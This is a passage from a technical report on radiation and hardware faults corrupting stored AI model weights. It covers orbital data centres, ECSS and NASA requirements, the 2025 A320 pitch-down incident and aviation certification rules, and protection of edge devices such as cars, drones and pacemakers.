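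The satellite may not record enough errors to check that estimate. The beam tests imply about nine silent errors a year for a chip that runs continuously. An orbit takes roughly 100 minutes, so a chip that ran for 20 minutes of every orbit would have about 1.8 errors in the planned one-year mission. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the chance of seeing no errors would be about one in six. Collecting ten errors would take more than five years. The mission could reveal a serious problem, such as an error rate ten times higher than expected, more easily than it could confirm the predicted rate.

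Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them. More running time would make the error counts more informative, and the link would let the satellites compare results.

### Starmind and the dispute over orbital data centres

SpaceX plans a constellation of computing satellites called Starmind. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has given SpaceX permission to deploy one million satellites, and expects the first launch in 2027. Their hardware, Kyber Galaxy, links 72 NVIDIA GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into one computer. Some of the products NVIDIA announced alongside Kyber Galaxy are still in development, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). NVIDIA's written announcement gives no launch date (News, *Nvidia, SpaceX unveil AI computing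 system for orbital data centers*, 2026).

In that announcement, NVIDIA lists radiation tolerance and "single-event upset recovery" among the system's features but gives no test results. Recovery could range from correcting a bit in memory to restarting a crashed GPU, and neither would necessarily catch a wrong sum that triggers no error report.

As a rough estimate, if each GPU had silent errors at the same rate as Google's TPU, one Kyber Galaxy would have about 650 a year, or one every 13 or 14 hours. A million such satellites would have about 20 a second. The rate for NVIDIA's GPUs could be much lower or higher, since they are larger chips with a different design and protection.

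Users care more about the share of wrong answers than about the total number of errors. Google estimates that a job occupying one chip for one second has a one in three million chance of containing a silent error. A job occupying all 72 GPUs for a minute would have 4,320 times the exposure, so about one in 700 such jobs would contain one. That is close to a worst case, because operators normally share the hardware among many users and one error may affect only some of them. Still, an error rate acceptable for a short reply may not be acceptable for an AI agent that works on a task for hours.

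Published views differ mainly in how much evidence they require. Google's researchers consider the error rate probably acceptable for inference and leave open whether it is acceptable for training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* states more confidently that error-correcting codes or procedures for detection and recovery can manage the effects of single particles. Error-correcting codes alone would not be enough, because they missed most of the silent errors in Google's beam tests. *AI Infrastructure in Space* goes further and asks operators to bound the probability that corrupted weights or other internal data affect a mission's outputs.

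Unlike an ordinary satellite, an orbital data centre has many identical chips, so it can repeat an important calculation on a second GPU and compare the results, as ByteDance does on the ground. But no technician can replace a chip that keeps failing, so the operator has to switch it off. Whether orbital data centres are worth building depends partly on how much capacity they lose to these checks and to failed chips, and nobody has yet published that figure from orbit.

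### What ECSS requires

European space projects take their rules from ECSS, a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and industry associations. ECSS publishes standards, which contain requirements, and handbooks, which give advice. The contract makes a standard binding on a supplier. Plettner (2024) notes in workshop slides that ECSS has about 25,000 requirements, from which ESA selects and adapts a set for each spacecraft.

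ECSS's *Radiation hardness assurance* (2025) is the main standard on radiation. It sets the requirements for the radiation programme that every project following the general ECSS parts standard must have. It covers accumulated dose, damage to the crystal structure of chips, and single-event effects such as upsets and latch-up. Its requirements apply to electronic components, so they cover a model's weights only as the contents of a memory chip. ECSS specifies what a project must achieve and leaves the method open, so a project can choose ECC, reloading or hardened memory as long as it can justify the result.

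The work follows the phases of a spacecraft's development, which slides from CERN set out:

1. In preliminary design, engineers define the radiation environment, analyse the shielding and set requirements for the parts.
2. In detailed design, they present the test results and work out how the circuits respond.
3. During production, they test samples from the batches of parts that will fly.
4. In flight, they analyse any failures.

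Batch testing is awkward for commercial chips. A manufacturer may change its production process without telling customers, so a good result for last year's chips may not apply to this year's.

A related ECSS standard from 2008 governs the calculation of upset and latch-up rates. SPENVIS, an online system for modelling space radiation, reproduces parts of its text. The standard requires engineers to determine the probability of latch-up due to protons or neutrons for parts that can latch up at a linear energy transfer below 15 MeV cm²/mg. Linear energy transfer is the energy an ion deposits per unit length of its path, adjusted for the density of the material. The standard assumes that protons can't cause latch-up in parts with a higher threshold. According to a note in the standard, this assumption becomes less accurate as chips contain more heavy elements, because a proton can knock heavier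 fragments out of them.

According to another note, latch-up cross sections can rise fourfold between 100 and 200 MeV, and by another 50% up to 500 MeV. A test at 67 MeV, like Google's, could therefore miss latch-up that would occur in orbit. NASA's 200 MeV test of the SAKURA-I accelerator was more demanding in this respect, although neither test used heavy ions.

Engineers who follow these rules get an upset rate for each memory chip, but the effect of an upset depends on which bits of the model flip. They can estimate how often upsets will change the model's answers by multiplying the upset rate by the share of bit flips that changed answers in fault-injection tests of that model.

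#### Software and machine learning

ECSS sorts software into four criticality categories by the worst result of its failure. Category A covers catastrophic results such as loss of life, B loss of the mission, C major degradation and D minor effects. Software that discards cloudy pictures would probably fall into C or D, while software that fires thrusters to avoid a collision would fall into B or higher. A project may put software in a lower category if another system can take over its function, which is a strong practical reason to supervise a model with simpler software.

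Conventional ECSS software rules were difficult to apply to neural networks. Brauer (2021), in *Handbook*, a talk for Airbus, listed health monitoring, attitude control and navigation by camera among the possible uses of AI, but said that AI could not then be verified for critical uses because the requirements assumed deterministic control programs. In response, an ECSS working group wrote a handbook. Hedegaard, in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI*, also says that the existing software standards did not fit machine learning well.

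ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidelines for preparing data and for training, testing and using models inside a "safety cage", conventional software that checks the model's outputs and blocks unsafe ones. Like other plausibility checks, the cage can stop errors caused by corrupted weights, but not wrong answers within the permitted range.

A second handbook, ECSS's *Techniques for radiation effects mitigation in ASICs and FPGAs handbook*, covers protective measures ranging from the chip's layout to its software and circuit board. According to its text, it offers only guidelines. Both handbooks are therefore advisory unless a contract makes parts of them mandatory.

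The radiation standard covers components, and the machine learning handbook covers how models are developed and used, so a project that wants explicit protection for stored weights should write its own requirement. For example, the computer could be required to detect any changed weight within a minute, stop using the model's answers and reload a verified copy. Engineers can test such a requirement by deliberately flipping bits, whereas a general requirement for reliability is much harder to test.

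### What NASA requires

NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), require safety-critical software to detect inadvertent memory modification and recover to a known safe state. A bit flip in a weight is such a modification, so a navigation model on which a crew's safety depended would need a way to detect it. One way to comply would be to check the weights regularly against a checksum and reload them from a golden copy if they have changed, as long as the craft can remain safe during the reload. The rule would not normally cover a model that only discards cloudy pictures.

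| Document | Status | Bearing on stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS radiation hardness standard | binding through the contract | upsets and damage in the memory chips |
| SPENVIS extracts from the 2008 ECSS standard | binding through the contract | calculation of upset and latch-up rates |
| ECSS handbook on radiation mitigation | advisory | techniques for protecting chips and memory |
| ECSS machine learning handbook | advisory | checks on the model's outputs |
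| NASA NPR 7150.2D | binding on NASA projects | detection of changed memory in safety-critical software |
| NASA-STD-8739.8B | binding on NASA projects | independent checks that software meets its requirements |
| NASA-STD-8739.10 | binding on NASA projects | selection and testing of electronic parts |

NASA projects can, with approval, adapt these requirements to their own risks. A cheap technology demonstrator can therefore fly commercial parts that a crewed spacecraft could not. NASA's *Avionics Radiation Hardness Assurance Guidelines* (2021) offers advice on testing and choosing parts but adds no requirements.

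The same NASA list also requires integrity checks on the software's inputs and outputs. These can help catch arithmetic errors that occur while the weights are intact, which the rule on memory modification does not cover. For example, a navigation model's output could be compared with the position predicted from the spacecraft's last known orbit.

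## Aircraft: the 2025 A320 recall and certification rules

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise, injuring 22 people. Airbus then found that the software in one of the A320's flight-control computers was vulnerable to radiation, and airlines had to check or change that software on about 6,000 aircraft. The computer runs conventional control software, not AI. But the incident is a rare case in which engineers suspect that a flipped bit moved an airliner, and an AI model that helped to fly one would fall under the same certification rules.

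### JetBlue flight 1230

JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These figures come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, whose record of the case appears in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

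On an A320, computers move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The aircraft has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers, which check each other's calculations, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). In normal flight, ELAC 2 controls the elevators and ELAC 1 stands by to take over.

JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2. The airline's engineers concluded from the flight data recorder that this computer had caused the pitch-down, and replaced it. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice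 from the BEA, the French accident investigators.

Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told airlines to remove software version L104 from one type of ELAC before the next flight. L104 was part of Airbus' Safety Beyond Standard upgrade package. Airbus had found that L104 on this hardware was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem, so airlines could reinstall the previous version, L103+.

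The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the change compulsory the same day. Aircraft without the affected computer kept flying, newer affected aircraft needed only a software change that took a few hours at most, and some older ones needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The order applied to 2,007 aircraft in the United States, about 550 of which had an affected configuration, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The FAA estimated the labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the change.

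On 8 July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft but lets airlines install other approved ELACs as well as those with L103+. In it, EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not establish the cause.

### What is established and what is inferred

Official documents confirm the pitch-down, the injuries and the software change. They also show that Airbus considers L104 vulnerable, although Airbus has not published the tests behind that finding. It is an inference that a particle flipped a bit on this flight, and none of the documents identifies the bit, the memory chip or the particle.

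The main argument for an upset is that Airbus found no other explanation. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out all but an upset. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Airbus having considered every possible cause. An upset leaves no damage, so inspecting the computer afterwards may never confirm it.

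The organisations also describe the cause differently. The NTSB recorded a concern with the design of the ELAC's software, and EASA referred in a separate notice to a susceptibility that a software update introduced. Neither document mentions radiation, and nor does the July directive. Only Airbus does, in a public statement that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" (Airbus, 2025).

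Space-weather researchers doubted this explanation because the Sun had been quiet. University of Surrey researchers quoted in Astronomy found that the aircraft would have been exposed only to normal radiation for its altitude. Mathew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, points instead to galactic cosmic rays, which arrive constantly from outside the solar system. SIDC also considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.

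Airbus could still be right that L104 is vulnerable to solar flares. A memory cell responds the same way to a neutron whether it comes from a solar flare or from cosmic rays, so software that can't handle an upset from one can't handle an upset from the other. But if cosmic rays alone can cause the failure, the risk was present on every flight, and airlines could not have avoided it by watching the space-weather forecast.

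Ordinary radiation causes many upsets across a large fleet. At about 10 upsets per gigabyte-hour, one megabyte of unprotected memory has an upset every 100 hours on average. If 6,000 aircraft each had one megabyte, an illustrative amount, and flew eight hours a day, they would have about 480 upsets a day. But the official documents describe a single pitch-down, so nearly all upsets must be harmless.

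*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Daniels, a software safety engineer who helped write DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep enough protected copies of critical data. He says this is a guess. It would explain how a software update could make unchanged hardware more vulnerable. Particles would flip as many bits as before, but the program would no longer catch one of the harmful flips.

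The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. It still lists the investigation as ongoing and has not given a probable cause. Investigators have examined the ELACs at Thales, the manufacturer, and sent other parts of the aircraft to their makers for testing, so they could still find another cause.

### Qantas flight 72

News reports often compare the JetBlue event with Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean on 7 October 2008, injuring more than 100 people. One of the A330's three air data inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's motion and the air flowing past it, had been sending data with false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

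The flight computers ignored a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as that period ended, they accepted it as real and pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau blamed the combination of this software limitation and the faulty unit, and Airbus redesigned the software.

Accounts differ on whether a particle made the unit fail. SIDC writes that the investigators considered an upset extremely unlikely, while Astronomy writes that they thought radiation might have flipped a bit. The conclusion that SIDC quotes doesn't name a trigger. In its final report, the bureau judged the other possible triggers unlikely but found too little evidence to decide whether a particle was responsible, which is closer to Astronomy's version. Qantas 72 is therefore not a proven case of an upset, but it shows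 how wrong data from one faulty unit can get past the checks even when two other units are working.

### How avionics engineers protect critical data

Airliners typically use ordinary chips with error-correcting (ECC) memory instead of radiation-hardened parts, according to Daniels. ECC does not protect every part of the processor, so engineers rely mainly on redundant channels, which are several computers or processors that do the same job.

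Each Airbus flight-control computer contains two processors, one that commands the surface and one that checks the command, whereas some other systems use three channels and a voter. If the processors' results differ by too much for too long, the computer disengages and another takes over. The delay prevents needless switches over brief differences, but it also lets a wrong command act for a short time. The A320 also uses different hardware and software in its two types of flight-control computer, so one design error is unlikely to affect both types. However, the two ELACs normally run the same software, and Airbus told airlines to change it in both.

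Engineers also protect individual values in software. In the early 2000s, Daniels worked on the computers that raise and lower the landing gear of the Airbus A380. His team used a hazard analysis to identify the critical values and kept three copies of each, one with every bit inverted. The value 3, for example, would be 00000011 in two copies and 11111100 in the third. If an upset changed one copy, the program could restore it from the other two. Inverting one copy lets the program detect a fault that sets the whole memory area to zero, which would otherwise leave three matching copies.

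The A380 software counted these corruptions and saved the count in permanent memory. Daniels suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude, but he gives no figures from the counters. The counts would help check estimates from particle-beam tests.

A third common practice is to compute checksums on critical memory at regular intervals. It appears in discussion paper 21 of DO-248C, a companion to DO-178C that explains the standard but adds no requirements. The paper also suggests ways to write programs so that an upset does less harm, such as avoiding tests for exact equality. For example, if a loop stops only when its counter equals 100 and an upset changes the counter from 98 to 102, the loop keeps running. A loop that stops at 100 or more would end.

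### When the critical data are millions of weights

These practices suit a program with a few hundred critical values. A model with 100 megabytes of 8-bit weights has 100 million, so each practice has to change in a different way.

#### Redundant channels

Two channels can each run the same model from separate memories and compare the results bit by bit. This catches almost any harmful upset in one channel. It does not catch errors that both channels share, such as mistakes the model learned in training or corruption already in the weight file when the airline loaded it.

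Running two different models, much as the A320 uses dissimilar computers, reduces those risks but makes upsets harder to detect. Suppose two models estimate the position of a runway from a camera image, and their healthy estimates differ by up to two metres. The comparator must allow at least that much disagreement, so it can't detect a flipped bit that moves one estimate by a metre. A designer who wants both kinds of protection may need two pairs of channels, with identical models within each pair and different models between the pairs.

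#### Triplicated data

Three copies of 100 megabytes of weights take 300 megabytes, which may be acceptable. Reading them is the bigger problem. A model that runs 10 times a second and fetches each weight once per run reads about a gigabyte of weights per second. Voting among the three copies at every read raises this to three gigabytes per second. Memory speed already limits many models, so the extra reads could make them much slower.

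Triplication is more useful for data that change, such as the position of the landing gear, because the program would have to update a checksum after every change. Weights stay the same throughout a flight, so ECC, checksums and a golden copy provide similar protection using much less memory.

Daniels's team could also use the meaning of each value to decide whether it was critical. Nobody can do this for individual weights because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, people can't interpret them or trace them directly to requirements. Fault injection can rank weights, but the rankings depend on the model and the test inputs, so treating every weight as critical is safer.

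#### Periodic checksums

Checksums also work for large models, but they take longer. A flight computer that uses 10 megabytes per second of its memory bandwidth for checks can check 10 kilobytes of critical data in a millisecond, but needs 10 seconds for 100 megabytes of weights. At 30 images a second, the model could produce up to 300 outputs with a corrupted weight before the check found it. The JetBlue pitch-down was over in 5 seconds. To finish a check every half second, the computer would have to read 200 megabytes per second for checks alone.

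For a model that controls something directly, periodic checks are therefore best used as a backup to ECC and either a second channel or an output limit, all of which act immediately.

Repairing the model takes time too. Reloading 100 megabytes from flash at 50 megabytes per second takes two seconds, during which another channel or a simpler controller has to fly the aircraft. Reloading only the damaged block is much quicker.

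### Failure conditions and probability targets

European and US certification guidance for large airliners sorts system failures into five classes by their effects on the aircraft. The more severe the effect, the less likely the failure must be and the more strictly the system must be developed.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | below 10⁻⁹ | A |
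| Hazardous | large loss of safety margin, serious injury or death of a few people | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | below 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | none | none | E |

A failure's class depends on the worst harm it could reasonably cause, even if a particular event does less. Flight 1230 ended with minor injuries, but the FAA wrote that the A320 fault could lead to the loss of "continued safe flight and landing", which matches a catastrophic failure. A target of 10⁻⁹ means an average of one such failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, flies about 17.5 million hours a year, so at that rate it would have a given catastrophic failure about once in 57 years.

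The rules for large airliners also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely. A single flipped bit can ruin a neural network's entire output, as the tests on the U-Net showed. If a network controlled the elevators, its designers could not dismiss such a flip as too rare. They would need something independent of the network to stop the wrong command.

Silent errors often fall into a worse failure class than software crashes. Suppose a model guides an aircraft towards the runway in fog. If it stops and sounds an alarm, the pilots can abandon the landing, which might count as a major failure. If it gives the runway's position as 50 metres to one side of where it is, with no alarm, the aircraft could land on the grass, which might be hazardous or catastrophic. A check that turns a silent error into an alarm can therefore move a failure to a milder class, where the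 probability target is 100 or even 10,000 times less strict.

Two 2023 standards from SAE International describe how engineers work this out. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how to assign assurance levels to their parts. ARP4761A describes safety assessment methods, including the hazard assessment that produces the classes, fault trees that combine the probabilities of separate failures, and analyses of causes that could make several channels fail at once. Neither standard is specific to machine learning. Under them, a flipped weight would be one possible cause of a wrong output, and the upset rate would help determine the probability.

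An assurance level describes how carefully a team must develop and check its work, not how often the result will fail. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. Meeting all 71 is meant to make design mistakes very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours, and it can't stop a particle from flipping a bit. Engineers use the probability targets to handle upsets and the assurance level to handle mistakes in the protective software. If an upset caused the A320 event, both kinds of problem were involved, because the particle strike was random but the software should have limited its effect.

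### What the existing standards ask of stored data

DO-178C allows a program to read some of its values from a separate file, called a parameter data item. An airline might use one to set limits or options without changing the program. Model weights fit this description because they determine what the software does but are not executable code.

The standard requires developers to verify that the file has the right structure and that each value is correct. For an ordinary parameter, such as the maximum speed for lowering the flaps, an engineer can compare the stored number with the aircraft's design data. But no document specifies the correct value of each weight in a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that a common measure of test coverage becomes uninformative, because a single input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Engineers can test the whole model's performance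 and show that the file on the aircraft is identical to the one they tested, but they can't show separately that each weight is correct.

DO-178C also calls for a way to detect software that is corrupt or incomplete when the airline loads it, and a checksum or hash on the weight file does this. The standard sets no interval for checking the data again in flight. If the safety assessment finds that a changed weight could be dangerous, a check becomes a system and software requirement that developers must implement and test like any other.

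Other documents cover the hardware and the effects of radiation:

| Document | Role | Bearing on weights after loading |
|---|---|---|
| DO-254 | assurance for the design of complex electronic hardware | covers ECC or voting circuits that a designer builds, not the values of the weights |
| EASA memorandum CM-AS-004 (2018) | guidance on radiation effects in aircraft equipment | applies to memory that holds weights as to any other memory |
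| DO-248C, discussion paper 21 | explanation of software protection | suggests periodic checksums on critical memory |
| IEC 62396 | series of standards on atmospheric radiation and avionics | supplies methods and particle fluxes for upset rates |

The memorandum covers equipment in general and came out two years before EASA published its first plan for AI. Daniels also lists an EASA safety bulletin, revised in 2021, and a 2016 FAA report on ways to limit the effects of radiation. Guidance on upsets had been available for years before L104 entered service, so the danger in the A320 case was already known.

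IEC 62396 uses a reference flux of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour above 10 million electronvolts, at 40,000 feet and a latitude of 45 degrees. At that flux, with Dyer's example cross section of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit, a gigabyte of SRAM would have 2.4 upsets an hour. This is about a quarter of the rate scaled up from the Saab flights, which used one older type of chip. Engineers assessing a real aircraft use the cross section of the part installed and consider the altitudes and latitudes where the aircraft will fly.

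As with spacecraft, engineers have to inject faults into the particular model to estimate how often upsets at this rate would cause dangerous answers. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a value through the program to see what would happen if it changed, but this is impractical for a network with millions of weights.

### The new rules for machine learning

#### The industry standard

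Aviation still has no published industry standard for developing machine-learning systems. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for avionics, have been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

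The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, stay fixed afterwards, and are used in parts that need assurance level C or lower. It would exclude a model in a part that needs level A or B, such as one with sole control of the elevators. Because level C corresponds to major failures, this cap should also limit the harm a corrupted weight can do.

The slides treat a deployed model as software, which is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They treat the supporting hardware, including memory and graphics processors, as "random hardware". The weights must therefore be correct when the developer delivers them, and later changes due to memory faults belong in the ordinary safety assessment. The slides describe no separate check for weights that change in flight.

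This division makes sense for random upsets, because aviation already has methods for handling them. It is less convincing for the models themselves, since the effect of a hardware fault depends on the model and hardware engineers can't estimate it without the model's developers. A developer who follows the draft should therefore pass fault-injection results to whoever does the safety assessment.

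The first edition also leaves out information security, so it doesn't cover attackers who choose which weights to change. EUROCAE plans a separate report on the security of AI systems, with the same target date.

#### EASA

EASA has taken the lead in writing rules before approving many applications. The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for models that assist pilots or work with them. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing on special requirements for a project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled data, and none in parts that need level A or B.

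By their account, EASA's guidance requires the developer to record every conversion of the model as it moves from the training computer to the aircraft, such as a change of number format, and to show that the conversion doesn't make the model worse. The model must then stay fixed and under configuration control, which means the developer knows exactly which version is on each aircraft. The hardware and software that run it must match those EASA approved, and any change to them requires an analysis of its effects.

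These rules prevent unrecorded changes by the developer or the airline, but they don't by themselves detect a weight that changes in flight. The analysis of changes could still help, because L104 appears to have made an unchanged computer more vulnerable to radiation, and retraining could also make a model more vulnerable. A careful applicant would therefore repeat the fault injection after each retraining, as Ruospo and colleagues recommend.

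In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in NPA 2025-07. According to the EASA summary, the specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and should later apply to other areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper. Its September 2026 overview lists no final version of the specifications and no follow-up proposal.

That overview, which EASA (2026) presented to a conference of aviation authorities, doesn't mention flipped bits or changed weights. It is only four pages long, so the omission is weak evidence about what the full specifications contain. EASA does ask in it how operators will detect worse performance, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A corrupted weight could cause worse performance or unexpected behaviour, and a cyberattack could corrupt the weights. But such monitoring may look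 for trends over weeks, and a bad command can do damage in seconds.

#### The FAA

The FAA considers AI systems project by project and plans to develop broader standards from what it learns. Its 2024 roadmap separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and the first approvals will be for fixed models. Where existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on an issue paper, which records how that project can show compliance.

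Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing. Collins chose a level D function because the pilots can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results, and they agreed on how to show compliance.

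That list of evidence includes nothing specific about weights that change after loading. This matters little for this function, because pilots would notice if a flipped bit made the network recommend 3,000 feet for a long flight, and a slightly inefficient altitude would only waste some fuel. The ordinary rules on hardware faults also apply, because the FAA adds new requirements only where the existing ones are inadequate. For a model with more control over the aircraft, the evidence would need to state explicitly how quickly the system detects a changed weight and what flies the aircraft in the meantime.

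## Road vehicles and other edge devices: engineering practice and safety standards

An airliner at cruising altitude is exposed to several hundred times as many neutrons as a device at sea level. Engineers still have to protect model weights in cars, drones, medical devices and factory machines, because radiation is only one source of errors, the hardware is often cheap, and a manufacturer may sell millions of the same device.

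### Sources of error on the ground

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues list three causes of soft errors at ground level: fast neutrons from cosmic rays, slow neutrons that react with boron in the chip, and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip itself.

Low supply voltage can cause errors even without radiation. The energy a circuit uses to switch falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so running a chip at 0.7 volts instead of 0.9 saves about 40 per cent of that energy. But at low voltage, a weak SRAM cell may fail to store a new value, or may flip when the processor reads it. Chips vary, so a voltage that works for one may be too low for another. Debnath and colleagues add that sustained heat and ageing make faults more likely, and that edge devices often have too little power to spare for hardware protection.

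Flash memory slowly loses the charge that represents its bits, especially if it is hot or worn from many rewrites. A manufacturer may write a model's weights to flash once and leave them there for the 15 years that a car is in use. The flash controller corrects a few wrong bits in each page, so the decay has no visible effect until a page has more errors than the controller can correct. To prevent this, the device can occasionally read the file and rewrite any page that needed many corrections, and it needs to do the same for the golden copy.

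Mechanics inspect airliners regularly, but a traffic camera or pipeline sensor may go unchecked for years. Flipped bits can accumulate during that time because programs read the weights without rewriting them, as Ruospo and colleagues point out.

Few beam tests have covered cheap edge computers. Rajappa, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *SMART*, put a Raspberry Pi 4 in a beam of 14 MeV neutrons while it classified handwritten digits. They tested a plain program and one that skips multiplications by zero, plus versions of both that ran each inference three times and took a majority vote. Wrong outputs appeared in 104 test runs, but only six of those runs included a wrong classification. The team reports no data on crashes.

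The plain program had 11 errors, which gives a cross section of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². To estimate a rate at sea level, Rajappa and colleagues counted only natural neutrons with energies close to 14 MeV, about 0.13 per square centimetre per hour, and got 0.08 FIT. If the computer is equally sensitive to all the neutrons in the New York reference flux, the rate is about 8 FIT.

Voting did not eliminate the serious errors. The two versions that skipped zeros, one with voting and one without, received almost the same number of neutrons, and each had three runs with wrong digits. A corrupted weight shared by all three inferences could explain this, but there were too few errors to show that voting made no difference.

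### From one device to a million

*An LPDDR4 Safety Model for Automotive Applications* (Steiner, Kraft and colleagues, 2021) uses a published DRAM fault rate of 0.066 FIT per mebibit (about a million bits). At that rate, a security camera that keeps 100 megabytes (763 mebibits) of weights in DRAM without ECC would have a memory fault rate of about 50 FIT, or one fault in roughly 2,300 years. A million such cameras running continuously would have about 1.2 faults a day.

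The number of cameras running with altered weights depends on how long each fault lasts. If every camera reloads its weights once a month, a soft error lasts 15 days on average, and about 18 cameras are affected at any time. If the cameras never reload their weights, about 2,200 are affected after five years. Most would still work well, because most bit flips do little harm. The owners of the others might report strange behaviour that disappears after a restart, so the manufacturer would find nothing wrong.

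The type of memory matters even more. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an estimate that a network with over 10 million parameters has a 10 per cent chance of at least one flipped bit in a month. In a fleet of a million devices, that would affect 100,000 a month. At the DRAM rate above, only about 15 of the million would have a fault each month if each stored 10 million 32-bit weights.

The higher estimate fits SRAM, since the sea-level rate calculated earlier from Dyer's figures gives 12 per cent for such a network. But Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also quote an SRAM rate about ten times higher than either. A manufacturer therefore needs measurements of the memory chip it uses before estimating how many devices will fail.

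### Safety processors, self-tests and updates

A driver-assistance computer often combines a fast AI chip with a slower safety processor whose two cores run in lockstep. The AI chip might locate pedestrians while the safety processor decides whether to brake. The safety processor checks the AI chip's messages and can send the chip test images, much as a satellite's hardened computer does.

Steiner and colleagues name several processors designed for the strictest automotive safety level, including Infineon's AURIX microcontrollers. Car makers have found it harder to get suitable memory, because memory companies developed DRAM for consumer devices and servers. Steiner and colleagues also describe a larger automotive chip for image models that relies on lockstep cores and ECC on its DRAM to reach the same safety level. Its designers did not publish the details of the ECC or the failure rates.

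At start-up, the computer can test its logic with known inputs and check its memory for stuck bits by writing patterns to it. It should also test its error protection, for example by flipping a bit in a test word and checking that the ECC corrects it. While the car is moving, the computer has to fit shorter tests between its normal tasks. A full memory test would overwrite the weights, so it usually has to wait until the car is parked.

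Updates need protection against power loss as well as forgery. A device can write the new weights to a spare area of flash, check their signature and run the new model on a few test inputs before switching to it. If the power fails during the update, the old model is still intact. The device can also return to the old model if the new one fails its tests, unless the old one has a known security weakness.

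### Devices with no safe "off"

When a check fails, the device should enter a safe state, a condition in which it can't cause serious harm. For many industrial robots that means stopping, but for other machines stopping is dangerous.

| Device | Danger if everything switches off | Possible response to a corrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver | sudden loss of steering assistance | warn the driver and reduce assistance gradually |
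| Driverless car | blocks a traffic lane | pull over using a separate, simpler system |
| Multirotor drone | falls | hover or land using a separate flight controller |
| Pacemaker | the heart may beat too slowly or stop | pace at a fixed rate using a simple circuit |
| Crane | drops its load | hold the load with a mechanical brake |

A multirotor drone stays up only while a controller adjusts its motors many times a second. If that controller is independent of the AI chip, the chip can restart in flight. But a drone that uses its camera to measure its position may drift during the restart, and an immediate landing would be dangerous over a crowd or a busy road. Its designers therefore need to provide a second way to estimate position, such as satellite navigation, that works for at least as long as a restart takes.

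A pacemaker sends an electrical pulse when the heart doesn't beat in time. If a model decided when to do this, a corrupted weight could make it withhold a necessary pulse or send an unnecessary one. Switching the device off would be safe for a patient whose heart rarely needs help but could kill one who depends on it. Pacing at a fixed rate, such as 65 beats a minute, isn't ideal for any patient, but it keeps the patient alive until a doctor can reset the device. The battery has to last for years, and frequent checks of a large model would drain it faster, so surgeons would have to replace the device sooner.

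### ISO 26262

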